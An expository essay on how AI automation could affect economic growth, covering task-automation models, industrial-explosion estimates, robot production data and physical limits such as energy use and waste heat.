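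To find the other two numbers, they needed to know how quickly machines had taken over human tasks. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

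Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over tend to use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. This fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, are easy to automate, while tasks evolution has made easy for people, such as walking, are hard to automate. The assumption matters because workers whose task is automated can concentrate on the remaining ones. At a σ of 0.3, this effect alone would raise output per worker by 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% in their adjusted labour productivity series. People's own improvement and all other progress therefore add up to at most −0.1% a year, and machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

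In this account, automating a task adds nothing at first, because a company switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti find that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had improved just as fast at their old ones, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The improvements would have been in tasks that were no longer holding the economy back.

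That result is fragile. If machines took over tasks at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains almost nothing. A σ of 0.1 lowers the 87% to 57%. The estimate has also changed between versions. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that automation explained essentially all productivity growth, and described their use of ChatGPT as the "weak link" in the results. A month later, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar they gave, *Past Automation and Future AI*, put automation's share at around half of economic growth. The argument that growth needed machines to spread to new tasks is more convincing than any of these figures.

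### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation leads to further automation. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace seen in private business since 1950. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere" after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did.

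The table uses Jones's figures from May 2026, which are slightly higher than those in the March paper.

| Simulation | Growth in 2040 | Income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the past | 2.3% | 4% higher | Growth reaches 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080 |
| Moore's Law everywhere | 13% | 3.2 times as high | Income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

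Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do the last few human tasks. If they do, growth explodes. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In their baseline, the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. When they extrapolate past trends, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so an explosion would become visible only around 2100. Income would then take roughly another century to become infinite.

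Even the slow simulation isn't slow forever. The baseline settles at a long-run growth rate of

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95, so if the population grows 1% a year, the economy eventually grows 19% a year. At a Φ of 0.9, it would grow only 9% a year. With a constant population, growth would eventually fade in either case. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The computer industry's figures give a Φ of about 2, yet weak links still delay the explosion by 40 years.

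The dates in the fast simulation are hard to take literally because it begins in 2020 with income growing 4.7% a year, which didn't happen. The simulation is more useful as an estimate of how long weak links could delay an explosion once the whole economy started improving like the computer industry.

### Will the past pace of automation continue?

Both simulations base their pace on historical data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains little that is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to focus research on the tasks holding them back. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Coey adds that AI might make research more productive, which data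 from past decades couldn't show. But Coey offers no alternative simulation and accepts that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In a more specific objection from July 2026, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, because general-purpose robots will learn many jobs instead of one. The blogger therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

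The two forecasts differ mainly about how fast machines will take over the remaining human tasks. A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows why this matters so much. It describes AI research, but it also works for an economy made up of complementary tasks:

maximum output = number of workers × (share of tasks people still do)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the most that a given number of workers could produce even with unlimited computing power. This maximum rises only as machines take over more tasks or people get better at the rest. The table assumes a constant workforce, no improvement in people's work and a σ of 0.3.

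| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Yearly growth in maximum output |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (the pace since 1950) | 2.5% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 169% |

Growth therefore depends on which rises faster, AI's capacity to work or this maximum. If AI's capacity grows faster, human tasks become the constraint, and output can grow no faster than the maximum. If the maximum grows faster, weak links don't stop the acceleration, and growth depends on the strength of the technological and economic loops. For example, if AI's capacity doubled every year, machines would have to take over 38% of the remaining human tasks each year for the maximum to keep up.

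Davidson and colleagues likewise conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. For growth to explode, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year has to keep rising. The table shows that a steady share, even a high one, produces steady growth.

Automation can also outpace the supply of computing power. When AI learns new tasks but the number of chips stays fixed, the same computing power has to cover more work, so AI also needs more efficient software or more chips.

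Sustained growth of 30% would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the pace since 1950. Something like this may already be happening inside AI research. Tadepalli's central estimate for the returns to capability was 3.45. Using a σ of 0.3 instead of his assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another would lower it to about 1.9, still above the threshold of 1. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the economy. Bayesian Investor supports the forecast partly with METR's time horizons, but those measure work on computers, which is very different from physical work such as rewiring buildings. Cognitive work will probably be automated faster than Jones and Tonetti's historical pace, but whether physical work will be too depends mostly on robots.

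### Tasks that people keep for themselves

Some weak links would remain even if AI could do the work. Governments might require a licensed person to do a job, companies might take years to reorganise, and customers might prefer a human. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones thinks this is because radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. Self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after a breakthrough race across the Mojave Desert in 2005.

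Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* introduces Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments about whether AI could raise growth to about ten times the rate now usual in frontier economies. The objections they considered included regulation, slow adoption and a preference for human work. They found most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how fast automation could happen.

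A preference for human work is the easiest of the three to quantify. If people always insisted on humans for tasks that make up 5% of the economy, free work on everything else would still raise output 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3 (see the first table). After that, growth would depend on the human tasks. But this preference applies mainly to things people enjoy directly, such as concerts, sport and care. A robot factory doesn't need any of these, so robot production could keep growing quickly even while spending on human services held down growth in the value of consumption.

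Regulation could limit growth more because it can stop construction and production as well as services. Its effect would depend on whether other countries followed the same rules, since a country that allowed more automation could grow faster and sell to the rest. Slow adoption is more likely to delay growth than to prevent it. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, but AI could spread faster if companies that adopt it quickly replace those that don't.

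### Fast AI progress with almost no extra growth

Weak links also explain how AI progress could accelerate sharply in some areas while the economy hardly changed. Suppose easily checked tasks, such as programming and mathematics, make up 10% of the economy and σ is 0.5. If AI makes those tasks ten times as productive, output rises 9.9%. Making them 100 times as productive raises the total gain to 11.0%, and even infinite productivity would raise it only to 11.1%. The second tenfold improvement would appear as a large gain on a benchmark of those tasks, but it would add only about 1% to GDP.

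Computers have already followed this pattern. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity, antibiotics and the internet may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest such invention.

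The comparison would fail if a narrow acceleration led to a broad one. A faster spreadsheet can't do its user's other work, but faster AI research could produce systems, including better robots, that do more kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues' "narrow" acceleration would then be only the first stage. It would stay narrow if methods that work on problems with checkable answers didn't help much with judgement, physical work or dealing with people.

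Some harms could arrive before the economic benefits. When production depends on many linked tasks, raising output much requires improving most of them, but disrupting just one can cause serious damage. An AI system that excelled only at software could therefore still help someone attack the financial system.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect AI to raise growth modestly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public. In each group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year. Government and private-sector forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

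In the survey's rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Their growth forecast is about two percentage points above the usual one. Free cognitive work would add a similar amount each year if its 19% gain arrived over ten years. Davidson and colleagues and Bayesian Investor expect far faster growth from highly capable AI.

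Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive, so faster AI progress alone might not bring their growth forecasts much closer together. The forecasts are weak evidence against an explosion, since no forecaster has seen an economy where machines could do most human work.

It may take a long time to tell from productivity figures who is right. In Jones's slower simulation, growth in 2040 is only about 0.3 percentage points above 2%, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

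## How fast could physical production grow?

How soon machines could take over physical work depends mostly on robots, which take much longer to make than copies of a program. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect one to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first.

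Rapid growth in physical production would start later than rapid progress in AI because physical work is harder to automate than software research, and data on it is expensive to gather. It would also be slower, partly because making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design, whereas a company that trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away. Davidson and Hadshar add that robot technology improves more slowly than AI. They estimate that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for algorithms. The estimate for chips falls within the range for robots, so the manufacturing delay is the better argument for slower growth.

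### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It could watch them through cameras, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing average workers close to the level of the best would double output, raising every firm to the level of the top firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

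The weakest step is multiplying these gains together. Top firms are ahead partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two gains overlap. Twice as many workers also can't make twice as much with the same machines. The combined gain happens only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

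- **Factories.** In 2022, each dollar of buildings and equipment in US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value, so the equipment could pay for a copy of itself in about two years. AI management might make it two to four times as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less.
- **Robots.** A $100,000 humanoid robot working day and night might do $240,000 of work a year and so pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and free AI design work lowers it to about a year.

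Both methods depend on large adjustments. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The robot method also values the robots' work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that such high returns would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than their earnings alone could fund.

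Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable data on how robot costs fall with production, so they looked at other industries. Costs halve after about three doublings of output in the economy as a whole, but after only a fifth of a doubling in computer chips. Solar power is close to the economy-wide average. Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* reports that its price falls about 20% with each doubling of capacity, so it halves after roughly three. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after between one and five doublings. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

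| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 17 hours | 24 months |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 52 months |
| 5 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Each row describes a singular curve, so it can't continue for long. When Davidson and Hadshar extend their range across a billion-fold increase in the number of robots, the doubling time falls to a few days at one end of the range and less than a second at the other. No factory could work that fast, so learning curves must stop being a useful guide well before then. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that cheaper robots don't help much if the factories and machines around them don't get cheaper too.

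The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from very small parts. Small objects are generally faster to build, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in about a day, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from this that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks.

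This is the most speculative of the three estimates. A fruit fly makes only more fruit flies, from food that other organisms have produced, and can't be directed to build other things, such as turbines. But biological growth rates aren't necessarily an upper limit either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that evolution can't make large short-term sacrifices to build infrastructure that would allow faster reproduction later, whereas engineers can.

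### An economy that copies itself

Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. The projection he made with it in 1945 of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but that no other technology improves.

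A toy economy shows how the calculation works. Suppose it has 100 identical machines, run by free robot labour. Each machine can either make 5 tons of metal a year or build 3 new machines a year. Each new machine takes 5 tons of metal, and 5% of machines wear out every year. The economy grows fastest with 75 machines making metal and 25 building machines:

- The 75 make 375 tons of metal.
- The 25 use all of it to build 75 new machines.
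- Five of the new machines replace worn-out ones, which leaves 70 extra.

The economy therefore grows 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months, without any new ideas. For a real economy, the calculation finds the highest growth rate, *g*, at which this holds for every product:

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

For machines in the toy economy, that is 75 = 0 + 5 + 0.7 × 100. For metal, it is 375 = 375 + 0 + 0.

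Using US tables for 402 industries in 2017, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. Each row of the table includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

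| Assumption | Doubling time with factories used as now | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 16 months | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

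The last row relies on a standard model of how much people save. In the article, Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

The cost of replacing workers is less certain than the table suggests. Binder writes in the article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth much, but in the technical series such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if factories are used as they are now. In the central estimate, one server replaces more than a hundred workers. That number depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

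Reaching the fast growth rate would also take years, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. If 95 of the toy economy's machines could only make metal, the other five would build 15 new machines in the first year, and the economy would grow 10%. If all the new machines then built more machines, growth would rise to 49% in the second year.

The real transition would be slower. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. If half of output is saved and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years (average growth of about 17% a year) and doubles again in another 2.3 years (about 35% a year). The size of the initial investment has surprisingly little effect on the timing. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if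 13% of GDP is invested in self-copying factories, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% is.

These figures measure physical output, and Binder doesn't convert them into GDP because full automation would change prices so much. Baumol's argument implies that GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

An older model gives a similar speed for a different reason. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), modelled an economy in which computers become cheap enough to do nearly every job. Its steady growth rate is

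(general progress + human share × population growth + computer share × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − computer share − share of other capital)

Hanson assumed that general technology improves 1% a year, the population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. Each input's share measures how much it contributes to output. Capital other than computers has a share of 0.5. Before machines take over human jobs, people have a share of 0.25 and computers 0.02. Afterwards, computers have a share of 0.27.

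Before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.02 − 0.5) = 4.3% a year

After: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.27 − 0.5) = 45% a year

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human and have a share of 0.05, it falls only to 27 months.

Hanson's estimate of 18 months is weaker support for Binder's result than it appears, because the two models differ on what drives growth. In Hanson's model, most of the growth comes from falling computer prices. If all technology stood still, growth would eventually stop, because doubling every worker and machine would raise output by only 71%. Binder assumes that it would double output, which requires that nothing uncopyable, such as land, holds production back. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep the estimate conservative, and also left out technology that improves with experience. When he added it, lowering the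 human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating.

Hanson's model is also too optimistic in assuming that new machines appear instantly and never wear out. Binder includes both building delays and wear. Hanson's result is therefore weak evidence for annual doubling in particular, but it shows that rapid growth follows from several different assumptions.

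### Mines, power and building times

Running out of metal is unlikely to stop the early doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output, so its costs could rise a lot without slowing the economy much. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore containing only about 0.15% copper, which would take more than three times as much equipment per ton of copper. Aluminium could, however, replace copper in most electrical uses.

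Energy is a greater problem. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power with batteries lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, and nuclear power lengthens it to about 17. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

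Solar power systems might also become much quicker to reproduce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long a power system needs to produce the energy used to make it. With present panels and full electrification, the power sector takes about 1.6 years to reproduce itself. A stripped-down system built to last one year instead of 25 could produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. With factories and delays included, such a system could double in ten days to a month. But some of its parts, such as a new type of solar cell, are not yet in mass production. Binder also accepts that robots and chips might then hold back the rest of the economy, because they need long supply chains.

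Slow construction lengthens the doubling time but doesn't stop growth. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. If buildings took two years to finish, their materials would sit unused for about a year on average. In Binder's model, that would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 14.

A more serious objection concerns supply chains. A reader of the series on LessWrong argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, since their production is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of all the equipment an economy needs, but conceded that the input-output tables might hide a shortage inside a larger sector. This is a real weakness, because the tables treat each industry's products as interchangeable, but a factory that lacks one special part can't use more of another instead.

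Some physical tasks might also still require people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if there were an essential physical task that machines couldn't do at any price, people would keep some work even with unlimited computing power. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, so engineers would have only a few years to automate what is left. The argument also assumes that the displaced workers could learn the remaining task.

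Permits and bans could cause longer delays. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any country to keep growth low. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban. But few places have the necessary suppliers, power and skilled builders, so restrictions there could still delay growth for years.

Another reader asked who would want to buy a car every other day. Others replied that an economy can grow by building factories, weapons or monuments that no consumer needs. In Binder's model, energy production would still double in under six years if people consumed 80% of output, assuming factories ran day and night and there were no building delays. But none of this shows that the machines' owners would choose to keep expanding. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the interview with Forethought, objected that Binder shows an industrial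 explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the calculation only estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if people built one.

### Robots and data centres in 2026

The number of robots in use was still small. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate production by type.

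| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid robot trend is hard to extrapolate because it starts from almost nothing and because buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) describes four regimes. The 2025 figures fit the first, in which robots exist only because human-run industry makes them. In the last, the robot population grows by building more robots.

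Binder argues that hardware isn't what holds robots back. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, so a capable AI could do the same, and AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble boxes. Prices are also falling, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But the supply of parts could limit how many robots get built. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that trade a motor's speed for force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's entire output of the scarcest types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

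New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best and usually two years or more in the West, although American companies can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Production can grow faster in an emergency. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

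If humanoid robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them soared, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume that people run the factories. They don't account for robots building robots, which could make growth faster after 2030. Binder's transition model, which starts from full automation, reaches about 20 million robots after four years. If each did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, they would replace 80 million of the world's more than three billion workers.

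Data centres are a useful comparison because AI companies have spent heavily to build them quickly. *In an AI Minute* describes how the race for chips has increasingly become a competition for power, grid capacity, cooling and land. Robot factories would need many of the same things, and at first they would depend on human builders and existing power grids. Binder's estimate of four to five years for the first doubling is therefore a better guide to the start of an industrial explosion than the headline figure of one year. Even those four to five years begin only once AI and robots can do all the work.

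## What limits would bring growth back down?

An economy that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times as large after a decade and a million times as large after two, so limits that now seem remote would soon matter. Ord distinguishes between a ceiling on the economy's size, a cap on the absolute amount it can grow each year, and a cap on its percentage growth rate.

The table applies each limit to the same process, which starts at 100 and grows 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. Without a limit, its growth rate would keep doubling every year.

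| Limit | Resulting curve | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Growth in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level can't pass 500 | Plateau | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| No year can add more than 50 | Straight line | 282 | 532 | 1,032 | 5% |
| No year can add more than 40% | Steady exponential | 362 | 1,948 | about 56,000 | 40% |

Only a ceiling on the total stops growth completely. A cap on the yearly increase lets the total rise forever, but each addition is a smaller share of it, so the growth rate falls towards zero. A cap on the percentage growth rate, which a minimum generation time can impose, stops the rate from rising but doesn't bring it back down.

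Real ceilings usually slow growth before they stop it. Ord models this by subtracting a drag that starts tiny and increases until it cancels growth. The drag might come from running out of improvements as a system nears perfection. It might also come from the strain of operating an ever larger and more complex system, which could stop growth while the system is still far from perfect.

### How far away are the ceilings on AI?

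Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit, given here roughly from the nearest to the furthest:

- Flaws in the AI system that starts the process could stall it early.
- Training data leaves out much of what people know, especially knowledge that nobody has put into words.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
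- Even perfect software and hardware would have the energy and matter of only one star until they reached others.
- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion might stop far short of an all-knowing or perfectly rational AI. Some discussions picture that result because they assume that only the last of these limits would end an explosion. Two explosions that began with different AI systems could also end at different levels.

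Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the remaining room for progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 orders of magnitude (9 to 15) |
| Better chip technology | about 6 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | about 5 |
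| More chips, with all the sun's energy | about 9 more |

The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13 for software, but Forethought's detailed estimate in the same paper is 12.

The software estimate is based on how efficiently humans learn. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top experts will take 10^29. Matching human efficiency would therefore reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of 100,000.

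Human learning could itself be improved on. In the paper on their simulation, published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden list the possible gains:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
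| Going beyond the natural variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Finding a better learning algorithm than evolution did | 3 to 30 times |
| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the five orders from matching human learning gives the range of 9 to 15.

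The first row matters most, but it is uncertain. It applies a rule for training language models, about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable connection, to a brain with about 10^14 connections and only 10^9 seconds of experience. If brains don't follow that rule, the ceiling could be several orders of magnitude closer. No recorded gain in AI software comes near 12 orders of magnitude either. Even the estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is little more than four orders.

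Chip technology has a firmer limit. Landauer's limit, a result in thermodynamics, implies that one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A simple operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases roughly ten bits, so an ideal chip could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for efficiency to improve by a little over six orders of magnitude, but the current kind of chip can probably improve by only two. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit.

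Forethought bases its limit on chip production on the energy available to AI. It estimates that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. If that share rose 100-fold and solar power on Earth supplied 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, AI would have 300,000 times as much energy, or about five more orders of magnitude.

Together, these gains come to 32 orders of magnitude, or 23 without energy from space. They look less extreme when measured by capability. Each advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has needed about 1,000 times more effective compute, so the whole software gain would produce roughly four such advances if that pattern continued. Forethought calls its estimates rough and notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do. The chip figures start from known physics, but the software figure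 is mostly guesswork, so the end point of an explosion driven by software alone is the hardest to estimate.

### Sunlight, waste heat and land

For the economy as a whole, energy is the easiest limit to calculate. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* estimates that people release about 23 terawatts of heat and that about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. The sunlight is about 5,200 times as large, or slightly more than 12 doublings, so energy use that doubled every year would equal it in about 12 years. If energy use doubled every 30 years, which is close to the recent pace, this would take about 370 years.

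Erdil and Besiroglu use a lower figure for sunlight and a higher one for energy use, which gives a lower ratio of 1,100. But this removes only about two doublings, or two years of growth in the fast case.

Waste heat would cause trouble sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a nuclear reactor that emits no carbon. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. They estimate the resulting warming as

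warming = *T* × [(1 + 4*Q* ÷ ((1 − *A*) × *S*))^(1/4) − 1]

*T* is the Earth's average temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *A* is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3), and *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,360 watts per square metre). The table starts from today's energy use.

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Warming | Time if use doubles every year | Time if use doubles every 30 years |
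|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8°C | 6 years | 180 years |
| 8 | 10 | 3°C | 8 years | 240 years |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C | 10 years | 300 years |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C | 12 years | 360 years |

After six doublings of energy use, waste heat would be about as strong as the greenhouse effect people have caused so far. After nine or ten, the planet might become uninhabitable. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which 10% to 21% more heating from the sun sets off a runaway greenhouse, where water vapor traps heat that evaporates still more water. Waste heat would reach the lower threshold about three doublings before energy use equalled the sunlight reaching the Earth. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) concludes that even a carbon-neutral world economy has a maximum size.

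Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat mainly because they are darker than the surface they cover. If the Earth reflects 30% of sunlight and panels reflect 10%, they absorb an extra fifth of the light that falls on them. Today's panels turn about a fifth of the light into electricity, so by this simple estimate they add about as much heat as they produce power. Panels at the theoretical maximum efficiency of about 70% would add less than a third as much heat as power, which would still delay the limit by fewer than two doublings.

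People could also produce more with each unit of energy. Abbot and Malani find that output per unit of energy rose 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020, while energy use grew 2.07% a year. If the population stopped growing and both incomes and efficiency kept rising at their past rates, the heat limit would move from about 300 years away to well over 1,000. These efficiency gains would barely delay the limit for an economy that doubled every year, because efficiency improving at 1.2% a year takes 58 years to double.

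When the economy would reach the heat limit also depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Abbot and Malani model an economy that keeps growing at its past rate by using extra energy to make up for any shortage of new ideas. It reaches the limit in under 100 years if β is 2.5, in just under 200 years if β is 1.1, and never if β is 0.9. Tom Murphy, the physicist whose simpler calculation they refine, told UC San Diego that he meant his figures to show that past growth in energy use can't continue indefinitely, not to predict what will happen.

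Output doesn't need land in fixed proportion, since builders can add floors, so land limits growth less than its area suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu count about 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of 100 million that are habitable, which leaves room for only six doublings of the built-up area, fewer than energy seems to allow. But by Abbot and Malani's figures, land use grew only 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew 3.85% a year.

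None of these limits is close enough to prevent an explosion from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that land and energy leave room for roughly a 100-fold expansion even without efficiency gains, which is enough for explosive growth if the move to full automation takes 20 years or less. They also consider unforeseen obstacles. Economic growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era and has met one major new obstacle in that time, slower population growth. Based on that record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another obstacle before growth speeds up tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true chance is much lower, but one past case is little evidence either way.

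### Growth beyond Earth

Moving industry into space would avoid the heat limit, because the waste heat wouldn't end up on Earth. By Forethought's figures, the sun's whole output is about 42 doublings above present energy use. An economy that doubled every year would use all of it in 42 years, and one that doubled every 30 years would take about 1,250.

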